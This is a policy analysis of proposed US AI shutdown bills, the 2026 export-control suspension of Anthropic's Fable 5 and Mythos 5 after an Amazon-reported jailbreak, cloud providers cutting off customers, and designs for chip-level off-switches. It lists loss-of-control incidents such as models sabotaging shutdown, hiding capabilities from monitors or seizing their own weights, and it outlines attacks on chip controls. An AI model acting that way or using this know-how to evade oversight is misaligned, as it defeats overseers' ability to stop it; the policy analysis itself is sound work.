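The Secretary would have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. The company could begin by throttling the model, either by slowing its answers, limiting who can use it or giving it less computing power. It could also disable a particular capability, suspend the model, shut it down, or move customers who depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether any of these steps might disrupt critical infrastructure.

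The phrase "deployment corrections" seems to come from AI policy research. "Deployment Corrections", a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, covers what developers should do when they discover a danger after releasing a model. Its responses range from restricting certain users to withdrawing the model. The bill does not cite the paper, but its corrections closely resemble these responses.

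Lieu's office says the bill would "establish" a graduated framework, but the text only requires the Secretary to consider one, so the Secretary could write rules without it. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, while the department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Companies might therefore have to build their shutdown systems before the standards are published.

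### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
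- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Examples of loss of control include a model that alters its safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only one of these requires harm. Read literally, the definition could cover a coding assistant that changed a permission setting to finish a job, and the company would have to report it within 15 days. The department might receive many such reports. But an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a minor case should not lead to a shutdown.

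The test is strict in that the incident must already have happened. If an evaluation showed that a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, the company might choose to restrict the model, but the Secretary could not order the company to do so.

The bill might not have covered either of the two events that its sponsors cite. An incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that a test is no longer controlled once the model is inside another company's computers, but "other structured testing" has no such condition. In the June case, officials worried that users could get around a model's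 safeguards, which does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident. A short amendment could include tests that affect outsiders, and it would be strange to pass the bill without one.

### The order, the appeal and the fines

The Homeland Security Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline for the stop itself.

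The department would then have to verify compliance by audit, remote readings, on-site inspection or some other forensic review. SB 1047 and the British clause have no such requirement.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request, and the bill would not suspend it during a court case.

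More importantly, the bill sets no end date for an order. A company that repaired its model in three weeks, long after the 48 hours had passed, would have no procedure for asking to switch it back on. The bill also sets no standard for deciding whether the repair was good enough.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and a hearing. A model that earned $10 billion a year would bring in about $27 million a day, so a company could make more by defying an order than it lost in fines. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue the company, and an injunction would probably be more likely than the fine to make it comply.

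### The FRONTIER Act's test

The FRONTIER Act mainly deals with published safety plans, audits and incident reports, and its heaviest duties fall on the companies that spend the most. The emergency power in section 8 would apply more broadly, to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. It sets no minimum revenue, so a company that had never sold anything could receive an order.

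The Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

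This test allows an order before anyone is hurt, so it could cover the dangerous evaluation result that the Kill Switch Act would miss. But the definition of "imminent" is loose. A risk can be present today even if the harm is unlikely for years, and a determined Secretary could use that reading against almost any model with a dangerous ability. A court might require the harm itself to be close, since the word would otherwise add very little.

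*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, argues that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it did no damage, but the Secretary could stop the model only if there were a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses. The criticism is fair, though a government that could suspend models over small incidents would need much tighter safeguards against misuse of that power.

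### Forty-five days without a judge

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent. An order would take effect when the developer received it. It would have to set a timeline for compliance, state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and, unless the order said otherwise, to later models trained largely on the original model's outputs.

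A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days, supported by a full written finding, and renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. A developer could apply at any point to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer had met the stated conditions or the imminent risk had passed. This is the most complete procedure for restarting a model in any of the bills so far.

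The deadlines could leave the Secretary little time to issue a final order, however. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If the developer waited until day 10, the decision could come as late as day 40. The Secretary could issue a final order only after that decision and while the provisional order was in force, which would be until day 45. If the Secretary missed the deadline, a decision after day 45 would be too late for a final order, and the bill forbids a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. A dangerous model could then return to service.

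A developer could have its model suspended without a judge ever ruling on whether the suspension was justified. No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional, and the Secretary could let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. For a model earning $10 billion a year, a 45-day suspension would cost about $1.2 billion in sales, and neither bill offers compensation. An early hearing before a judge, while the order stays in force, would be a reasonable safeguard.

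After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to move quickly and could overturn or suspend the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, half the Kill Switch Act's maximum. But anyone who wilfully broke an order, or got someone else to break it, could also go to prison for up to ten years. An executive who might treat a fine as a business cost would probably take the threat of prison more seriously.

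| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| When | After a covered incident | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| What it can stop | Inference and access | Development, release and internal use |
| How long it lasts | No limit set | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Duty to prepare | Yes | No explicit duty |
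| Duty on the government to verify the stop | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations |

The bills could also conflict. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both as written, the Homeland Security Secretary could still respond to lesser incidents, but a developer could challenge an order issued in the worst emergencies. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence.

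### Selling models and renting out chips

A cloud company that resells a frontier model could well be a covered entity under the Kill Switch Act, because the bill does not require the company to have developed the model. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, would probably qualify if those sales came to at least $500 million a year, and would then need its own means of stopping the models.

The bill has no rule for counting revenue when a model is only one part of a product, such as an office suite with an AI assistant. It also describes the model that the company must be able to stop as a technology "of such covered entity". A reseller might argue that the model belongs to the developer, although a court would probably find that this reading defeats the purpose of covering companies that only operate a model.

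A company that only rents out chips would probably fall outside the bill. OpenAI pays Oracle to supply machines, but OpenAI itself offers the models to the public. A landlord such as SB Energy is one step further removed from the models. SpaceX might be covered because of its own Grok models, but that would not require it to prepare to stop Anthropic's models on the machines it rents out.

If OpenAI refused an order, the Homeland Security Secretary could fine it or seek an injunction, but could not use the emergency power to make Oracle disconnect it. The department could subpoena Oracle's records to see which machines were still running. The department might also try to add hosts to the definition of a covered entity through its annual updates. The bill would have it consider which companies' activities could advance AI in areas such as cybersecurity, and a large host's activities arguably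 could. But a host might object that Congress wrote the law for companies that offer AI to others, and that the department had gone well beyond updating a definition.

Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who has "actual notice" of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. This resembles the rule that US federal courts use for injunctions, which stops a defendant from evading an order by having someone else do what it forbids.

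The wording would probably bind a cloud company that knew of an order to suspend a training run and kept supplying the machines for it. The case would be strongest if the company's own software scheduled the job, and weaker for a landlord that supplied only electricity and cooling. A cloud company that resold a suspended model would also be at risk. A business that had independently downloaded an open model would have a better defence, because running its own copy does not obviously count as taking part in the developer's release.

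But the bill requires the Secretary to serve the order only on the developer, and to publish only final orders. A cloud company might receive no official notice for the first 45 days, and it is unclear whether a news report would count as notice. The Secretary should send each host a copy at once, with enough detail to identify the machines. Otherwise a host might, out of caution, cut off everything the customer runs, or it might do nothing.

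The FRONTIER Act also does not require hosts to prepare. A cloud company could be fined $10 million a day for taking part in a suspended training run, even if it never had a legal duty to build or test a way to stop one.

### Halting a training run without a licence

Only the FRONTIER Act gives the government a clear power to halt training. Its orders can suspend "development", whereas the actions listed in the Kill Switch Act all concern a model's operation or people's access to it. A court could easily conclude that Congress had left training out of the Kill Switch Act, because the Act does not require companies to prepare for a training stop and defines "covered technology" as a system already "developed" with the required amount of computing. The Homeland Security Secretary could argue that an order "may include" the listed actions, which suggests that others are possible.

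The FRONTIER Act also has a gap, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run can take weeks to reach that threshold even on a very large cluster, and until then a developer could argue that no frontier model exists. The definition of a frontier developer weakens this argument, because it includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model. The drafters evidently meant to cover unfinished runs, and could make this explicit by counting the computation a developer plans to use.

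Neither bill requires permission to train. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that large developers would only have to register with the Commerce Department. The department would license independent verification organisations, which would assess the biggest developers at least every six months. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but could not itself stop the model. If a verifier lost its licence, this would not affect anyone's right to train a model.

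The FRONTIER Act would probably also prevent states from creating a training licence. It would bar them from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including requirements to get outside approval before training a model if those requirements are meant to reduce catastrophic risk. The federal government could then order a halt in an emergency, but no authority would have examined the training plan before the run began. Once an order lapsed, the developer could resume without showing that the run was safe.

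### Support, criticism and the end of the session

Lieu's office says that ControlAI, the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI support the Kill Switch Act. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is weak evidence that voters want a cabinet secretary to control the off switch, because few people would object to having one in principle.

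Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that the bill would help the industry, because developers who can stop their AI agents will be able to sell them for more sensitive work. That seems right about a company's own controls, but a government's power to switch off a model could deter buyers abroad. According to Politico, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

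The FRONTIER Act's supporters include the Alliance for a Better Future, which praised its "meaningful emergency response authority" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Much of the opposition concerns state law. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Lieu also called a ceiling "a little dangerous" when nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years, according to a report on his website. Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not published the text itself by late November, Broadband Breakfast reported.

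Progress has been slow. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for the bill to go through committee in September, with new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

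The Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu had told CNBC, in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that hacks by rogue AI agents made the bill urgent. He now wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Lieu would be in a better position to do so, since House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House agenda from January.

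## Times a model or a cloud customer was actually cut off

The US government used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to force two frontier models off the market six weeks before members of Congress introduced their two shutdown bills. Cloud companies have also cut off customers without any AI statute. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in 2021, and in 2025 Microsoft suspended the oil refiner Nayara Energy and withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit. These cases are the best evidence so far of how fast a company can pull access and who is harmed when it does, though none of them involved stopping a training run.

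### From phone call to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners who use it to find and fix flaws in software. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to stop hackers from using it.

Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got around some of its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

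A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still running when the deadline passed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Users had lost access by about 10 pm, roughly nine hours after the phone call and less than five after the letter. Anthropic had spent the afternoon disputing the danger and complied only once the demand had legal force.

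Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement would last "until further notice", according to the Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although Americans could lawfully have kept using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, so it can't identify a Canadian tourist in Chicago as foreign. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because the export rules do not count foreigners with US permanent residence as foreign persons.

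### The stated reason

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason, but Anthropic understood that the jailbreak was the cause. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said publicly that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed such evaluations to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No other department had reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require such a review.

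Anthropic says the jailbreak revealed very little. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive it showed Amazon's report to, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

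If those tests are right, removing Fable took almost nothing away from attackers. The government's better argument was that a small hole in the safeguards might lead to a larger one, and that the model behind them had hacking abilities its rivals lacked. An official told Axios that other models did not meet the bar Mythos had set. This argument could justify a short pause while experts examined the problem, but it does not explain why the order applied only to foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

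The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complains that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. Anthropic had said publicly at the launch that a jailbreak was possible, because it thinks no developer can yet make a model immune to them. A standard that forbade all jailbreaks would keep every frontier model off the market.

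### Who lost service

Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which presumably counts everyone who could have used it. Business customers lost it as abruptly as everyone else. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. Amazon Web Services (AWS) revoked access for all users of Bedrock, its service for renting ready-made models, at Anthropic's request. Running sessions began to fail, and new requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026).

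The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed up, so most customers had a substitute within the same service. Fable had also been public for only three days, and few businesses can have come to depend on it. Losing a model that had been in use for a year would be much worse. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent signs up new clients, runs compliance checks and sends out contracts. The firm might cope without it for a few days, but an outage of weeks or months could be disastrous.

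Losing Mythos probably hurt security more, because its users were defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered without it. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, which, as Rozenshtein points out, could have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Customers had little hope of compensation. Anthropic's standard terms, which NEPIC quotes, let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the customer's losses. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that under many other contracts, the small credits customers get for an outage are inadequate for an 18-day suspension, which may still be too short to let them end the contract. It suggests that customers negotiate remedies that grow with the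 length of a suspension, including help with moving to another model.

The developer lost money too. *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay by a former White House official who was about to join OpenAI, argues that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, Fable was offline for about a fifth of it.

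### How access came back

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the permission covered the institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but that Lutnick did not mention Fable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to Anthropic's services the next day and to the cloud companies' platforms shortly afterwards.

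The list of approved institutions would have been useful on the first day. Anthropic could not check the nationality of millions of individuals, but it knew which organisations had Mythos. If the first letter had exempted vetted organisations and their staff, defenders could have kept using Mythos while Anthropic worked on the public version.

In return, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. It would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

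Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers, who were not neutral because they had represented a customer suing over the order, correctly point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic could fix the next jailbreak just as quickly and still not know whether that was enough to avoid the requirement.

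### Is using a model remotely an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

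Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second provision, in the export regulations, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision is an obvious basis for a ban that covers users such as British hospitals or Canadian lawyers.

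A more basic problem is whether anything was exported. Exports include sending a controlled item abroad and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". But a person using Fable never receives the model. It runs in a data centre and sends back only answers to the user's questions.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the existing rules mostly favour Anthropic's customers. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, provided no technology or source code was transferred. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code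 from it.

That last exclusion bears on the government's argument about distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign companies of training their models on its models' answers, so access to the models might slowly transfer the technology. But the same could be said of object code, which the rules do not cover.

Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer explaining how to build a cyber weapon might count as an export by itself, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This argument would work better against particular answers than against a whole model. Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

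The government's case is strongest for the weights, since anyone who has them has the model. It could plausibly require a licence before a foreign employee handled them. That would not affect ordinary users, because the weights stay on the servers.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests that lawmakers doubted the department already had that power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing before the text became public, called the legal framework plausible on its face.

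No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company claimed that every day without Fable eroded its ability to survive. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Without a ruling, the department could send the same kind of letter again. The next developer would also face criminal penalties if it refused and then lost in court, so it would probably comply before contesting the order, as Anthropic did.

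### A licence with no published conditions

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence ten days after President Trump signed the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. One person familiar with the episode described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

The Hyperdimensional essay objects more to the lack of a standard for approval than to government control. It says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval, and predicts that officials would keep refusing until they had a standard. Officials instead approved Fable within weeks, but they did so through a private settlement with one company, which gives other developers little idea of what would satisfy the department.

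This had already affected OpenAI. On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners, at the government's request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. The process is not very voluntary if companies that decline to follow it can expect a letter like Lutnick's.

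On 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick what "principled distinctions" the department was drawing between models and what guidance developers could rely on (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). Two of them, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, each introduced a shutdown bill the following month.

The administration's defence is that it acted quickly and resolved the problem in just over two weeks. Kessler also doubted that more regulation would mean more security. No published standard will anticipate every danger, which is a reason to let officials act first in a real emergency, but not a reason to leave out an end date or an appeal. Anthropic did not object to the power itself. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical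 facts".

### If the letter had gone to the cloud companies

Lutnick sent the order to Fable's developer, Anthropic, which carried it out. Amazon and Microsoft, which also offered Fable, then cut off access for their own customers. An order sent only to Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have removed Fable from their catalogues that evening, but the model would have remained available in Anthropic's own app.

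To stop Fable in the app, the government would have had to order Anthropic's compute providers to stop running it on their machines. Unless Anthropic told them which machines were running Fable, the providers would also have had to cut off Opus 4.8, which customers were using as a fallback. Anthropic rents from several providers, so one acting alone would only have reduced its capacity.

Nationality would have been no easier to determine. A cloud company may know that its customer is a bank in New York, but not which of the bank's employees are Indian citizens.

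An order to Amazon would have put it in a particularly awkward position, because it had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic and had itself reported the jailbreak. Amazon would have had to decide how much of Anthropic's business to switch off. The order would also have had a weaker legal basis, because the department had long held that renting out computing power was not an export.

The hosts would still have mattered if Anthropic had kept refusing. The R Street Institute, which criticised the order, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, and the data centres are the nearest thing to one. A cloud company told in advance which machines ran Fable could have disconnected them when the first deadline expired at 2:30 pm, but without that information it had only the cruder options.

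### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told it that AWS would suspend its account just before midnight Pacific time the next day. Amazon said Parler could not or would not remove posts inciting violence, and gave 98 examples from the previous weeks. Amazon had been raising the problem since November, but gave Parler little more than a day's notice of the suspension.

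Parler went offline on schedule and sued on 11 January, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. The contract did allow 30 days before an ordinary termination, but another clause let Amazon suspend a customer immediately on notice for breaking Amazon's rules, and terminate the account on the same grounds. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service, noting that Parler had not denied breaking the rules. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued in a state court instead.

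Amazon easily cut off Parler's account. Other large hosts then turned Parler away, and it stayed offline for about five weeks until a smaller company took it on. Amazon preserved Parler's data and offered to help move it, which is a good way to treat a suspended customer who may later prove to be in the right.

The notice Parler received would be a poor precedent for cutting off a dangerous AI system. In the last hours before the shutdown, volunteers archived most of Parler's public posts. A developer with a day's warning could copy a model's weights many times.

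The contract also allowed Amazon to suspend service but did not require it to do so, or to practise doing so. Anthropic's suspension clause is similar in this respect. Both clauses protect the supplier from its customers, but they would not help a regulator if the supplier chose to ignore its order.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns just over 49 per cent of Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft cut off its email and Teams messaging. Nayara said it received no warning and also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

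Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft was applying its own reading of European sanctions to an Indian company and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the service after eight days, before the court ruled, and the case ended on 30 July.

Nayara's staff moved to an Indian email provider and the refinery kept running. The sanctions themselves seem to have hurt the company more, by making it harder to find ships and buyers. Still, a law from another continent had led Microsoft to cut off communications at a company that supplies fuel to thousands of filling stations. A British or American shutdown order could reach as far if it went to a cloud company with customers around the world. Because Microsoft backed down, the case leaves open whether a provider may do this under an ordinary Indian contract.

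### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft, whose terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

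Microsoft withdrew the services without reading the ministry's files. It relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft left the ministry's other contracts in place, including those for cyber security. A provider can evidently withdraw particular services without closing the account, at least when the services are separate products.

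Microsoft's delay weakened the suspension. It took seven weeks to act after the story appeared, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days. An Israeli official said the suspension did no operational damage. No court case appears to have followed. Microsoft had good reason to investigate before punishing a customer, but it could have frozen the data in August while it investigated. A regulator worried about a model being copied would want the data frozen before the investigation began.

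### What a training run would change

Amazon and Microsoft needed no new technology to cut off these customers. Cloud companies suspend websites, mailboxes and storage accounts every day, often for non-payment. They have less experience stopping a job that runs on tens of thousands of chips and uses software designed to restart it after every failure. Anthropic's shutdown in June doesn't show how a cloud company would do this, because Anthropic was withdrawing its own models from users and knew exactly where those models were.

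Providers would also have different incentives with a frontier developer. Parler and Nayara brought in a trivial share of their providers' revenue, and keeping either would have exposed the provider to public anger or legal risk. A frontier developer can be worth more than $1 billion a month to its host. Amazon's dropping Parler in a weekend is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat Anthropic in the middle of a training run.

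These cases are also a biased sample, because they became public after a provider acted and somebody complained. Outsiders rarely hear about it when a cloud company investigates a customer and decides to do nothing, so nobody can tell from these cases how often providers hold back. There appears to be no public record of a cloud company stopping a frontier training run against the developer's wishes, or of a government asking a provider to try.

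## Off switches built into AI chips

A shutdown order to a cloud company works only if the company obeys it. Some researchers want to remove that dependence by designing chips that stop working unless someone outside the data centre keeps renewing a cryptographic permission, called a chip authorisation. A regulator could then halt a model by not renewing the authorisations for the chips it runs on, and the owner of the machines could do little to prevent it. No AI chip on sale appears to work this way, but engineers have worked out some of the designs in detail.

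### From random number to signed permission

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the fullest design, a "deadman's switch" that stops the chip when its permission runs out. It works this way because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, or to one that its owner has shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Each chip would contain many small circuits called security blocks, and every block would go through the same cycle:

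1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and holds back the part of the chip it controls.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser. This could be a national regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs that number with a secret key and returns the result.
4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
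5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block lets through. At zero, the block stops working until it receives a new authorisation.

The public key in the chip can check a signature but not produce one, so someone who took the chip apart and read every circuit would find nothing that helped them forge a permission.

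The random number stops an owner from using the same authorisation twice. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed twice a day for five years. They would use

10⁶ × 10⁴ × 2 × 1,825 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹³ authorisations.

Petrie's random numbers are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The chance that a new number matches one from any old authorisation is about 1 in 10²⁵.

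### Why each chip needs thousands of blocks

Petrie's design puts many security blocks on each chip, so that breaking a single lock is not enough to unlock it. Each block controls a small function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending packets of data left or right. Attackers of computer systems usually need to succeed only once, but here they would have to defeat nearly all the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, then start again on the next chip. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with $1 billion to spend that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

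The blocks would take up little room. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors,

which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 transistors a block is a tight budget, because makers of bank cards and payment terminals have found that protection against eavesdropping and interference takes extra space. But even if each block had to be ten times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 5 per cent of the chip, and a designer could also use fewer.

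Petrie considers several kinds of attack, including design flaws, tampering with the voltage or the circuits, programs that avoid the guarded parts of the chip, and advances in codebreaking. As the main defence, a chip could carry several independently designed kinds of block, some with different cryptography and some with none, so that a single flaw would not compromise them all.

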